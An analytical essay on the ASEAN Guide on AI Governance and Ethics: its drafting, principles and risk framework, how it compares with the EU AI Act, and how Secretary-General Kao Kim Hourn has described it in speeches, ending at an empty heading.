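# Kao Kim Hourn on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

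## Where did the Guide come from, and what was Kao's part in it?

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the Guide) advises organisations in Southeast Asia on how to design, deploy and oversee artificial intelligence. It is voluntary, so nobody faces a penalty for ignoring it. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) built the Guide around seven principles and added recommendations for governments. The digital ministers of its member states endorsed the Guide in Singapore in February 2024.

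The Guide was the ministers' project, with Singapore in the lead. Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN's Secretary-General, was in Brussels while they endorsed it. He has since presented it at regional and international meetings.

### ASEAN and its Secretary-General

ASEAN was founded on 8 August 1967. Its constitution is the *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (ASEAN, 2007), which the leaders of its ten member states at the time signed in Singapore. The January 2026 reprint of the Charter lists eleven members, including the newest, Timor-Leste (ASEAN, 2007). Timor-Leste attended the 2024 digital ministers' meeting only as an observer, so the members that backed the Guide were the other ten.

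ASEAN has no parliament, and none of its bodies can pass laws for the members. Under the Charter, decisions rest on "consultation and consensus", so in practice one determined government can hold up a text that the other nine want. If consensus fails, the ASEAN Summit, where the heads of state or government meet, may decide how to settle the matter. For economic commitments, a formula called "ASEAN Minus X" lets some members go ahead without the rest, although all of them must first agree to use it. Members also promise not to interfere in one another's internal affairs.

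Below the Summit, ministers meet by field. The ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN) is the yearly meeting on digital policy. Such bodies carry out the Summit's decisions, strengthen cooperation in their field and send recommendations to the bodies above them.

The Secretary-General serves all of these bodies but does not command them. Under the Charter, he holds the rank of minister, has four deputies and runs the Secretariat in Jakarta. He monitors how far members carry out ASEAN's agreements and decisions, and reports to the Summit every year. He takes part in ministerial meetings. He may also present ASEAN's views to outsiders, but only within "approved policy guidelines" and the mandate members have given him. He may not take instructions from any government, including his own.

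The Charter does not let Kao make rules for the members or punish a government that breaks one. Even when a member loses a formal dispute and does not comply, he only monitors and reports, and the leaders decide what to do. He has even less authority over the Guide because it is voluntary. He can recommend it and report on its use, but he cannot require anyone to follow it.

Kao, the first Cambodian in the post, took office on 9 January 2023 for a single five-year term (ASEAN, 2023). According to his official ASEAN biography, he held senior foreign-affairs posts in the Cambodian government from 2004 to 2022 and founded the University of Cambodia. He also represented Cambodia on the task force that drafted the Charter, which sets the limits of his current office.

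### Drafting the Guide

The project became public a month into Kao's term, when the digital ministers met on the Philippine island of Boracay on 9–10 February 2023. In their joint statement, which appears on the Singapore digital ministry's page *The 3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting and Related Meetings at the Philippines* (MDDI, 2023), they noted that a study of the region's AI landscape was complete and "welcomed the development" of a guide during 2023. They did not say who had proposed it. The plan probably predates Kao's arrival, since ministers seldom welcome an idea they are hearing for the first time.

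It is unclear whether Kao attended the Boracay meeting. Night Owl's *3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2023) reproduces a Philippine speech from the meeting that opens by greeting the "ASEAN Secretary-General", by title only. This does not establish that Kao was present, because the greeting may have been addressed to the office rather than to someone in attendance.

Singapore's role is much better documented. Three sources told Potkin and Wongcha-um that Singapore was leading the drafting talks, as they reported for Reuters in June 2023 in *Southeast Asia to set ‘guardrails’ on AI with new governance code*. The officials they spoke to would not describe the contents because ASEAN's process was confidential. A spokesman for Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information tied the work to Singapore's turn as chair of ADGMIN in 2024 and promised a "practical and implementable step"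 towards trusted use of AI.

The drafters had little national law to harmonise. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano surveyed the region that August in a commentary for RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore. Thailand had published a draft decree on AI services. Indonesia had a national strategy that the president had not yet signed, and Malaysia and the Philippines were at the planning stage. Singapore had chosen to build testing tools before committing to legislation. Several other members had announced no plans.

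### The European Union's campaign

The European Union wanted Asian governments to go further. Its AI Act, then still a bill, would bind companies by law, and the EU hoped other countries would copy it as many had copied its data protection rules. Reuters' *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asia* (2023) reports that the EU and its member states sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, to argue for new duties on technology firms, such as disclosing AI-generated content. Seven people close to the talks described a lukewarm reception (excerpted by the website OODA Loop). Many governments preferred to wait and see. A Singaporean official told Reuters that the country would rather watch the technology develop before adapting its rules.

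Reuters revealed the draft on 11 October 2023 in *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions*. Its reporters had reviewed a confidential copy. The draft was then circulating among technology companies for comment, and Meta, IBM and Google had received it. The drafters named no category of AI use as unacceptable, whereas the EU's bill proposed to ban some uses outright. They asked companies to take countries' cultural differences into account, in a region whose governments disagree widely about censorship and hate speech. They recommended risk assessment and staff training but left the specifics to companies and local regulators. They also warned of deepfakes and misinformation but left each country to work out its own response.

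Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had moved to regulate AI before anyone fully understood its harms and benefits. Technology executives liked the draft because it kept their compliance costs down. An IBM vice-president was pleased that it aligned closely with the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

Wang, in *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance*, a 2024 essay on a London School of Economics blog, observed that no Chinese company appeared to have received the draft, and suggested that worries about data security might explain it. The evidence that Chinese companies were left out is thin, because Reuters gave three names as examples, not as a full list. Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, a study for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, describes a wider consultation that included all member states, industry and ASEAN's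 "Dialogue Partners", the outside powers with formal ties to the association. China is a Dialogue Partner, so Beijing had a channel even if Chinese firms did not. Fong does not list civil society groups among those consulted.

"Defying" the EU is too strong a word for the outcome. A European Commission spokesperson told Reuters that Brussels was not seeking full harmonisation and cared most about similar principles. The EU did fairly well on principles. Fong reports that its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics served as a foundation for the Guide's seven principles. But the EU did not get ASEAN to adopt its law, with its prohibited uses and enforcement.

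ASEAN members can bind themselves by treaty when they choose to, as they did with the Charter, so Reuters was not quite right to explain the Guide's voluntary form by remarking that all ASEAN policies are voluntary. In 2023, while the Guide was in draft, members opened negotiations on a legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). The lack of a regional legislature therefore cannot be the whole reason for a voluntary guide. Fong gives a better reason, that members differ so much in digital skills and regulatory capacity that anything more ambitious "would miss the mark". The German broadcaster DW pointed to politics, saying that governments with such different systems knew how hard it would be to agree on matters like censorship. A voluntary guide could leave those questions to each government instead of settling them first, as a treaty would have required, and the ministers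 had it within a year.

### The Singapore meeting

The fourth ADGMIN took place in Singapore on 1–2 February 2024. Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, chaired it, and Thailand's digital minister was her deputy. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2024) gives the Guide one of its twenty-eight paragraphs. In it, the ministers endorsed the Guide as setting out ASEAN's approach to "governing and leveraging the power of AI" and described it, with its use cases, as a "practical and implementable tool" for trusted deployment. The Singapore ministry's spokesman had used nearly the same phrase the previous June, which is another sign that Singapore drafted the Guide.

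In the same paragraph, the ministers welcomed a recommendation to set up a working group on AI governance under the meeting of senior digital officials that prepares ADGMIN's work. The group's tasks would include some initial work on generative AI. ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024), which the ministers adopted on 2 February, was a little firmer. In it they agreed to collaborate more closely on emerging technologies, "including through the establishment" of the group, and gave it the job of advising on how to implement AI governance frameworks. Neither document sets a starting date or a budget.

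The ministers almost certainly approved work that was already finished. Both documents carry the heading "ENDORSED as of 31 January 2023". The year must be a mistake for 2024, because the ministers refer to events of late 2023. The day suggests that officials had settled the wording before the meeting opened. The published file of the Guide has "201223" in its name, so its text was probably ready by 20 December 2023.

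Teo (2024) explained the Guide to the delegates on the opening day, in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting*. She said that all members had an interest in supporting AI adoption and in protecting their societies from its irresponsible use. She called the Guide an "important signal" to AI developers and policymakers around the world to keep the region's needs in mind, and argued that common guidelines would help them meet those needs in a more unified way.

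In the joint statement, the ministers offered the Guide as a tool for organisations that deploy AI in Southeast Asia. Teo was talking largely to people outside the region. She had reason to, since many of the digital services ASEAN citizens use come from elsewhere, as she had just reminded her colleagues. The Guide succeeds as a tool if local organisations adopt it, but its success as a signal depends on whether foreign developers and regulators take notice.

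Teo treated non-binding texts as meaningful. Earlier in the speech she had cited the United Nations' eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, which are also non-binding, and argued that ASEAN had shown its seriousness by working out how to implement them. She thanked each member state for its contributions to the Guide but mentioned neither Kao nor the Secretariat.

Satvinder Singh, the Deputy Secretary-General for the ASEAN Economic Community, attended the four days of meetings for the Secretariat, according to a press release of 2 February (ASEAN, 2024). The release doesn't mention Kao or, more surprisingly, the Guide, and it contains no remarks by Singh. It covers the digital divide, DEFA and a memorandum with China. So the statements on record for the Guide in Singapore are Teo's, as chair, and the ministers' collective one.

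ASEAN (2024) had announced that Kao would lead the Secretariat's delegation to two ministerial meetings in Brussels on the same two days, 1 and 2 February. He met the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, on the first day (ASEAN, 2024) and briefed the foreign ministers of both blocs on their relations on the second (ASEAN, 2024). He appears to have made no public statement about the Guide on either day. He did attend the digital ministers' next round of meetings, in Bangkok in January 2025, where he was present at their session with China (ASEAN, 2025).

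## What does the Guide ask organisations and governments to do?

Most of the Guide's advice is for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, rather than developers, who design or produce one. A bank that buys a scoring model from a software firm is a deployer, and under the Guide it is responsible for the model's decisions even though it did not write the code. The Guide has two short sections for governments near the end and encourages them to consult the rest when they make policy.

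The Guide covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that mostly recommend, filter or predict. It leaves generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code, for later, and ASEAN took it up in the Expanded Guide of January 2025. But one of the original Guide's six use cases does involve generative AI, describing how Singapore's government approves products built on large language models.

They also confined the Guide to "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the Guide covers such technology, and the Guide has no definition to settle it. The more natural reading is that it covers dual-use systems but not purely military ones.

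The Guide is voluntary and does not replace any present or future law, so companies must still obey the law of each country where they deploy AI. It can recommend more than national law requires, but it does not give new legal rights to the people an AI system affects.

### The seven principles

Transparency means telling people when an AI system is in use, what part it plays in a decision, what data it uses and for what purpose. Explainability means giving the reasons for a decision in terms a range of people can follow. A shopping site might tell customers that it bases recommendations on their purchase history. A hospital system that predicts cardiac arrest might show doctors that age and blood pressure contributed most to a prediction. When a model is too complex to explain this way, ASEAN accepts substitutes, such as an audit trail or proof that the system gives the same answer to the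 same case. These are weaker than an explanation, because a system can give the same wrong answer every time.

The Guide's principle of fairness and equity is that AI should not worsen existing discrimination. Deployers should test regularly for bias, correct what they find and check that the training data represent the people the system will serve. They should avoid basing decisions on traits such as gender or ethnicity, but the Guide encourages them to use those traits to check the results. It does not choose a definition of fairness or set a limit on how far results may differ between groups.

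The Guide treats safety and security as separate duties. For safety, it asks deployers to assess the risks before launch and make sure that a person can step in, or that the system can shut itself down, before it does harm. The driver of a self-driving car, for instance, should be able to take back control easily. Security means protection from attack, including attacks specific to AI such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. The Guide recommends encryption, access controls, security tests and a plan for responding to incidents.

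Human-centricity means that AI should benefit people and not exploit the vulnerable. Deployers should avoid "dark patterns", designs that trick users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a default setting that shares their data. They should also test a system with a varied group of internal users and consider how it will affect jobs.

The privacy and data governance principle covers who may see data, when, and on what legal basis. Organisations should get consent where it is required and collect only the data they need. The Guide cites privacy laws or decrees in six member states as examples, and much of the principle amounts to obeying such laws. It also says that a standard data-protection assessment is too narrow to serve as an AI risk assessment.

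The accountability and integrity principle makes deployers responsible for what their systems decide, so they need clear reporting lines and should, at a minimum, record and correct errors. The robustness and reliability principle calls for systems to perform consistently and cope with faulty or unexpected input, which deployers should confirm through rigorous testing before launch.

These principles sometimes conflict. The Guide recognises one such conflict, and allows a company to keep the workings of a fraud detector secret so that criminals cannot get round it. Fairness and privacy are harder to reconcile. To find out whether a model treats an ethnic minority badly, a company needs to know who belongs to that minority, yet the Guide also asks companies to minimise their use of sensitive data. It warns against deleting such data too early but gives no rule for deciding when the need to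 test outweighs the intrusion on privacy.

### The four-part framework

The framework turns the principles into tasks for a company. The Guide mentions credit scoring among the uses that could entrench discrimination, but it has no lending case, so the example here is hypothetical. A mid-sized bank buys a model that uses personal loan applications to predict who will repay.

The Guide starts with internal governance. A company can set up a new body to oversee its AI, such as an ethics board with members from law, technology and other fields, or it can extend its existing risk management. More senior people should make the decisions about riskier systems. At Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate among the use cases, a management committee vets all AI processes. The Guide concedes that a dedicated board may be too much for a small firm. The bank in the example could give the job to its existing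 credit-risk committee, name one manager responsible for the model, and train loan officers to understand its scores and limits.

In the next part of the framework, how far a human must take part in decisions depends on risk. ASEAN asks companies to judge how likely a system is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. Severity includes the effect on lives, livelihoods, privacy and markets, and whether anyone can undo the damage.

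| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Both low | The system may act on its own, but the company still owes users information about it |
| Medium | In between | Full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry |
| High | Either or both high | Close human control; where both are high, a human should generally make the decision |

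The Guide uses three terms for the human role. "Human-in-the-loop" means the system only recommends and a person decides. "Human-over-the-loop" means the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. "Human-out-of-the-loop" means the system acts without any human override.

The scheme is looser than it looks. The Guide illustrates it with a four-box grid in which likelihood and severity are each high or low, but defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability. Taken literally, that leaves no box for medium risk. The Guide sets no numerical thresholds, because harm differs from sector to sector, and two banks could reasonably put the same model at different levels. It also lets companies consider whether human involvement is practical, and gives high-speed trading as a case where it is not. This is realistic, but whether oversight is practical doesn't measure how harmful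 a system could be, and a system that moves too fast for anyone to check may be more dangerous for that reason.

If the bank wrongly refuses a loan, a family could lose its shop or turn to a moneylender, though it can usually apply elsewhere. The likelihood of harm depends on how often the model errs and for which applicants. Personal loans probably belong at medium risk or above. The bank might let the model approve small loans under supervision and have an officer decide every proposed refusal. This helps only if the officer examines each case. The Guide warns of "rubber stamping", where a person grows so used to an accurate system that they approve its occasional mistakes.

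Operations management covers the system from planning through data collection, modelling and testing to daily use. The bank should assess the risks before it collects any data. If its past borrowers were mostly salaried people in cities, the model may misjudge farmers and market traders. Removing ethnicity from the data will not be enough if home address reveals it. The bank should therefore compare results across groups before launch, using data that the developer did not use for training.

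The bank also needs reasons it can give to applicants. The Guide suggests explanations such as "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". Because the bank bought the model, it should use the contract to get the developer's help with explanations and settle who is liable for what.

After launch, the bank should watch for a fall in accuracy as conditions change, for example in a recession, and retrain the model when necessary. The Guide warns against training a system on its own output, because doing so may reinforce the system's earlier biases. Lending is especially prone to this because a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

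The last part is communication with stakeholders. The bank should tell applicants that an AI system scores them and how the score affects the decision, and give them a way to correct wrong data. For a fully automated decision with a significant effect, the Guide calls it "reasonable" to let the person ask a human to review it. The Guide also suggests considering an opt-out where feasible, which here would mean an ordinary assessment by a loan officer. The bank also needs to tell its staff how their jobs will change.

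This is where the Guide's voluntary status matters most to an applicant. A bank that follows the Guide will explain its decision to her and review it, but if a bank does neither, she can complain only under whatever national law applies.

### The risk assessment template

An annex to the Guide contains a template with 39 questions, which ASEAN adapted from a self-assessment guide by Singapore's privacy regulator. Developers, deployers and ethics committees can use it. The first of its five groups of questions covers the purpose of the system, and the other four cover the four parts of the framework. The operations group has 23 questions, and each of the others has four.

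Some questions can be answered yes or no, such as whether the company has checked that the expected benefits exceed the costs, and whether it will test the system on different demographic groups. Others need a written answer, especially the one about the probability and severity of harm. Most questions have suggestions beside them, nearly all of which begin with "consider". The bank would write its answers in a blank column and keep them for audits or challenges from customers.

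The form produces no score and doesn't go to a regulator, so a careless company could fill in every box without changing anything. An honest company would still find it a useful checklist, because it brings out problems, such as missing data on rural borrowers, that are cheaper to fix before launch.

### How the EU AI Act differs

The European Union's AI Act also demands more safeguards where AI could do more harm, but its legislators did much of the risk classification themselves. The European Commission describes four levels, from minimal risk up to "unacceptable" uses, of which the Act bans nine, including social scoring. The Guide, like its draft, bans none. Credit scoring for loans is on the EU's high-risk list, so a European bank cannot just decide that its model is harmless. The bank will face binding requirements on matters such as human oversight, and the model's supplier will face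 them on data quality and record-keeping. EU regulations bind private companies directly, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, larger companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches. A Southeast Asian bank using the Guide picks its own risk level and faces no penalty under the Guide for choosing badly. The practical gap is narrower for now because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses like credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

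### Recommendations for governments

ASEAN makes five recommendations to national governments:

- Train workers and students in AI, including its ethics, and help people whose jobs it changes.
- Support AI companies with grants, open government data and easier flows of data across borders.
- Fund research, and set up "sandboxes" where developers can try out products under supervision.
- Promote tools that help businesses apply the Guide, such as AI Verify, Singapore's testing software.
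- Teach the public about AI's benefits and risks, including how to recognise misinformation.

Most of this is policy for growing an AI industry. The five recommendations do not include passing an AI law or appointing an AI regulator, although the Guide does not prevent governments from doing either.

The three regional recommendations are meant to keep the Guide in use and up to date. One is for a working group on AI governance, which the digital ministers welcomed when they endorsed the Guide. Its members would build regional tools, advise countries that want to adopt parts of the Guide, and propose updates.

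Another recommendation is to adapt the Guide to generative AI. The Guide lists six risks: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and inherited bias. It suggests digital watermarks to identify AI-made content and a framework that divides responsibility among the parties that develop and use a system.

The remaining proposal is to compile a compendium of examples from organisations that follow the Guide, in the hope that others will copy them. The Guide's six existing use cases suggest that it may be hard to make such a collection representative. Three come from Singapore, and the others from Aboitiz, the Indonesian platform Gojek and the global accounting firm EY. A small lender in Laos would find little in them that resembles its own position. The use cases also read more like company profiles than evaluations, and none describes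 a system that failed.

### Costs, skills and the case for flexibility

Fong, an economist, supports the Guide's light touch but doubts that every firm can afford to follow it. The safeguards require technical, risk and compliance staff. She cites research on data protection in which the smallest firms spent more on compliance per employee than large firms did, though less in total. Large firms can spread the cost of a tool over many employees and keep experts in house, whereas small ones may have to hire consultants. She fears that the Guide could widen the gap between large and small firms. ASEAN's concession on ethics boards helps a little, but a small lender would still have to test for bias and monitor its model.

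The experts may not be available either. Fong cites an industry estimate that the Asia-Pacific region was short of 2.7 million cybersecurity professionals in 2023. Her figures on costs and staffing make her concern plausible, but they come from privacy, finance and cybersecurity, and none measures the cost of following the Guide.

She also finds that governments and businesses are not equally ready. Singapore and Malaysia lead the region in an index of government readiness for AI. But in a survey of companies by the technology firm Cisco, 71% of respondents in Indonesia were in the two best-prepared categories, compared with 48% in Singapore. These figures don't show that Indonesian firms are ahead, because the survey records how prepared business leaders believe their organisations to be, and Singaporean managers may be harder on themselves. The survey also covers only organisations with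 at least 500 employees, which excludes the small firms that worry Fong most.

Her remedy is to introduce the safeguards in stages, starting where the risk is greatest. Finance and healthcare could go first, with tax breaks or matching grants to help small firms pay for training. The Guide already links human control to risk, but it contains little advice on what a firm should do first if it cannot do everything at once.

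Fong would also give more attention to people AI has already harmed, since the Guide is mostly about prevention. Governments could begin by updating existing laws, such as those on copyright, because that is quicker than writing new ones. But legal remedies need working courts and regulators. On the World Bank's rule-of-law measure, ASEAN's high-income members averaged the 89th percentile worldwide in 2021 and its upper-middle-income members about the 58th, while Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam generally ranked lower. In the countries least able to enforce a binding rule, victims also have the least chance of redress without one.

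Those differences are the best argument for flexibility. When Fong wrote in mid-2024, Singapore had detailed AI guidance, while Brunei and Laos had no AI governance policy. She also argues that regulators know less than companies about daily operations and so may impose unsuitable safeguards. In an article for Lawtech.Asia, Huang and Lee likewise prefer the Guide to a copy of EU law because the Guide takes account of the region's economic and social conditions, though they accept that each country must still adapt it. Huang leads AI policy for Google in the Asia-Pacific, and Google was among the companies that received the draft, but the article gives the two writers' personal views.

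The argument for flexibility does not justify everything about the Guide's design. Countries at different stages may need different timetables and levels of detail, but they could still agree on a few minimum protections. Fong herself wants a "minimum common denominator" of safeguards, because AI services cross borders. Human review for anyone refused a loan by an automated system would be a natural candidate, since it needs no ethics board or specialist software. The Guide includes this review, but only as one more thing for deployers to consider.

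## How has Kao described the Guide?

Kao has called the Guide a "baseline standard", a framework for "coherent AI regulations" and a source of "practical guidance". Only the last description is close to what the ministers endorsed. He discussed the Guide in speeches in July 2025, August 2025 and July 2026, and in an op-ed in November 2025. He talked mostly about economic growth and the need for countries to work together, and never called the Guide voluntary or risk-based or listed its seven principles in any of them.

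### Early mentions

On 7 June 2024, four months after the Guide's endorsement, Kao recommended it to ASEAN's science ministers in Siem Reap, Cambodia. According to The Phnom Penh Post (2024), he told them that AI could add 10 to 18% to the region's GDP but might also affect 1.2 billion jobs worldwide within a decade. He presented the Guide as ASEAN's response and as a "baseline standard" for governing AI. That phrase is the reporter's paraphrase, but Kao probably said it, because he used it in two later speeches. He also said that the Guide helps organisations deploy AI and recommends national and regional action, which is more than he told some later audiences about its contents. ASEAN's summary of the speech mentions neither AI nor the Guide.

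Later that year, Kao focused on skills when he spoke at the launch of the AI Opportunity Forum at ASEAN's headquarters. According to ASEAN's summary, he praised a project supported by Google's charitable arm to train 5.5 million people, and linked AI to the region's competitiveness.

On 15 January 2025, the day before the fifth ADGMIN opened in Bangkok, Kao spoke at an ASEAN–China forum there. *Beijing's pace in digital tech appreciated*, a China Daily report (Yang, 2025), quotes him as looking forward to building "robust frameworks" for responsible AI with China. The report does not mention the Guide, which was then almost a year old. Kao then attended the ministers' meeting, but ASEAN's account of it (ASEAN, 2025) quotes no remarks by him.

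Kao mentioned the Guide again in June, in a recorded message to a UNESCO forum on AI ethics, also in Bangkok. ASEAN's *Recorded Remarks at the 3rd UNESCO Global Forum*, a one-paragraph summary, lists it first among several ASEAN initiatives. The others were the Expanded Guide, the Responsible AI Roadmap (steps for policymakers from 2025 to 2030) and a proposed ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as AI SAFE. Since then, Kao has usually presented the Guide as the first item in a series.

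### "Coherent AI regulations" and "baseline standard"

Kao made his largest claim for the Guide at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, before an audience that included China's premier and the UN Secretary-General. In *Keynote Speech, World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, Kao (2025) said that by adopting the Guide, ASEAN had established "our regional framework for coherent AI regulations and cross-border collaboration".

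This description overstates what the Guide does. The Guide contains no regulations, and ASEAN set out more modest aims in its introduction. It wanted to encourage "alignment" within the region and make national frameworks interoperable (able to work together even where they differ).

The phrase may have come from the Secretariat. In June 2024, ASEAN (2024) said a discussion of the Guide in Jakarta helped lay a foundation for "developing coherent AI regulations and standards". ASEAN presented coherent regulations as something the region hoped to develop, but a year later Kao spoke as though the Guide had already put the framework for them in place.

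He was more careful at a UK–ASEAN summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. Bernama's *AI Can Be A Force For Empowerment Through ASEAN-UK Collaboration* (2025) quotes him as saying that harmonising regulations across ten diverse economies would take "sustained effort and resources". This describes ASEAN's position much better than his remarks in Shanghai did.

Kao's phrase "baseline standard" is harder to judge. In *Special Address, ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, delivered in Kuala Lumpur on 12 August 2025, Kao (2025) called the Guide a baseline standard that also balanced AI's economic advantages and risks. He was right if a baseline is a starting point, but wrong if it is a minimum, because a company can do less than the Guide recommends without breaking any rule. The word "standard" has some support, since ASEAN wrote in the Guide's introduction that no "intergovernmental common standard"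 yet existed to define principles of AI governance and guide the region's policymakers. But people who hear the head of an intergovernmental organisation speak of a baseline standard will probably think of a minimum.

Kao spoke at two other events connected with the summit. According to ASEAN (2025), he discussed regional governance frameworks at a roundtable for ministers. He also opened a workshop for officials and business leaders on what ASEAN called the region's "evolving AI safety landscape".

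### The op-ed

Kao came closest to the Guide's own wording in *ASEAN's 2045 Vision, Powered By Technology Transformation*, an op-ed that the Malaysian news agency Bernama published on 18 November 2025. He wrote that the Guide and its generative AI supplement offer "practical guidance" to organisations that want to design, develop and deploy "traditional AI technologies". The sentence follows the Guide's opening line almost word for word.

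The description is accurate about the Guide but not about the supplement, which ASEAN produced because the Guide had left generative AI for later. The Expanded Guide (ASEAN, 2025) distinguishes traditional from generative AI. Most likely, someone added the supplement to a sentence about the Guide.

Kao also argued that ASEAN's approach had to be "uniquely Southeast Asian: inclusive, collaborative, and people-centred". This is reasonable as a hope for the future, but it describes the Guide less well, because the Guide draws on European and UNESCO texts, and ASEAN also cites principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Guide is Southeast Asian more in its flexibility and examples than in its principles.

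### 2026

On 15 January 2026, Kao addressed the opening of the sixth ADGMIN in Hanoi without mentioning the Guide, which the same forum had endorsed nearly two years earlier. A Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE) website carries the text, *Keynote Remarks at the ADGMIN Opening Ceremony* (2026), which does not name the speaker but closely matches ASEAN (2026)'s summary of Kao's remarks. He asked the ministers to put connected technologies to productive use, regularly involve businesses in making digital policy, and prepare workers for new tools. He also thanked Malaysia for initiating AI SAFE. In an interview the same day, reported in VietnamPlus' *Vietnam shows leading role in ASEAN's digital strategy*, he praised Vietnam for leading work on the region's next digital masterplan and for concentrating on implementation.

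Kao also left out the Guide when he opened a China–ASEAN centre for the AI industry in Beijing on 24 May. This is more surprising than leaving it out when addressing ministers, who already knew it. In *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center*, Kao (2026) said that "we must move beyond the issue of AI governance principles" and focus on deploying AI at scale. The Guide consists largely of principles and advice on applying them. But he also wanted the centre to promote responsible AI, and he suggested that AI SAFE could help test whether models comply with rules. He also spoke of developing an AI governance framework that would reflect a consensus between ASEAN and China.

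Eight weeks later he was back in Shanghai with a different emphasis. On 18 July, in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, Kao (2026) warned that the longer AI develops without "universal rules", the harder it will be to steer. The two speeches are consistent if he meant that ASEAN has settled its principles and should now act on them. But he did not say so, and the AI companies in his Beijing audience could easily have taken his advice as permission to think less about governance.

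In Shanghai he again called the Guide a baseline standard. Just before that, he said ASEAN had developed an "ASEAN AI Governance Framework" in 2024 to build consensus on promoting AI through a "principle-based approach". This framework is almost certainly the Guide rather than a second document, since the Guide came out that year and has a long section headed "AI Governance Framework". ASEAN (2026)'s summary of the speech also refers to a framework but doesn't mention the Guide.

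Kao fairly describes the Guide as "principle-based". In these texts, this is the closest he comes to saying that the Guide is not a set of binding rules, but a listener would have to know the jargon to understand that. The term also doesn't establish whether compliance is mandatory, because governments can write broad principles into law.

### What he leaves out

Kao mentions legal force when an ASEAN agreement has it. In the op-ed he promoted DEFA, the digital economy agreement, as the first "regionally binding" one of its kind, and in July 2026 he called it "legally-binding and region-wide". He does not say that the Guide is voluntary, though this would take only one word. A short speech cannot cover everything, and a diplomat will naturally present his organisation's work in a good light.

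Others have described the Guide more plainly. In *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the US-ASEAN Business Council called its approach "light-touch" and "risk-based", and welcomed it as more pragmatic than European law. ASEAN's own business bulletin, written for companies, called it "business-friendly" (ASEAN, 2024).

The absence of the term "risk-based" matters most when Kao compares ASEAN with other powers. He made this comparison in Kuala Lumpur in 2025 and repeated it almost unchanged in Shanghai in 2026. In his account, the United States balances innovation with safety and social responsibility in its AI Action Plan. China takes a "sovereignty-focused approach" in its Global AI Governance Initiative, through which it hopes to shape global norms. The European Union has passed the first law to regulate AI across all sectors "based on risk assessment". He then turns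 to ASEAN and the Guide.

The real difference between the European law and the ASEAN Guide is that only the European law binds companies. Both are risk-based, although this comparison gives the impression that risk assessment sets Europe apart. Kao's description of the Guide as balancing economic advantage and risk most resembles his description of the American plan. He does not rank the three powers or say which of them ASEAN should follow. In Shanghai, however, he proposed closer coordination with China on standards and safety norms, while hoping that governance would not be left to "the largest powers".

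### His argument for shared guidance

Kao made his fullest case for the Guide in Shanghai in 2025. He said AI can raise productivity and help millions of businesses grow, especially small ones. But AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, have no ethical reasoning and can cause harm when no human oversees them. Generative AI adds to the danger through misinformation, deepfakes and threats to cybersecurity. Without good governance, he warned, AI could deepen inequality, entrench discrimination and erode privacy. He concluded that countries must act together, and presented the Guide as ASEAN's response. A year later he added that no country could manage the problem alone.

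The premises are reasonable, but a guide to traditional AI is an odd response to them. Its advice on human control is relevant to agents but has little to do with deepfakes. The Expanded Guide deals with generative AI directly, and Kao was right to mention it in the next sentence. But it lists "frontier and systemic risks" under a heading for "future consideration".

Kao's reasoning also supports common rules with some means of enforcement, which is more than he asks for. If AI's harms cross borders and no state can handle them alone, a company in one country that ignores the Guide can hurt people in another. A voluntary guide may still be a sensible first step for governments that could not agree on more. Kao could defend the Guide on those grounds, but in these speeches he never tells his audience that it is voluntary.

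### "AI must not surpass or replace humans"

Kao said in Kuala Lumpur in 2025, and again in Shanghai in 2026, that countries have different interests but share a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". He was talking about AI SAFE and international work on safety, not directly about the Guide. He did not say who shares the consensus. The Kuala Lumpur speech has ten footnotes, but none for this claim.

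The Guide's position is different. Its principle of human-centricity requires that AI benefit people and not exploit them. A system more capable than any human could in theory meet that requirement. The Guide also allows low-risk systems to act with no human override, and it recommends retraining for people whose jobs AI changes. There would be little need for that retraining if AI were never to replace anyone's work.

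Kao also doesn't seem to believe the statement literally. In Beijing he cited a World Economic Forum projection that 92 million jobs worldwide will disappear by 2030, partly because of AI, although new jobs should outnumber them by 78 million. In the op-ed he welcomed AI that helps Thai doctors detect eye disease in remote areas with few specialists, and AI that forecasts Vietnamese floods up to a week ahead. He presumably means that humans should stay in charge. According to ASEAN's summary of another speech in Kuala Lumpur, he put it better there, saying that people must remain "at the heart" of digital change, as creators and stewards of technology as well as its users. Many governments could agree to that, but a ban on AI that outperforms humans would be a far stronger commitment, and nothing in Kao's speeches shows that ASEAN's members have made it.

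### The figures

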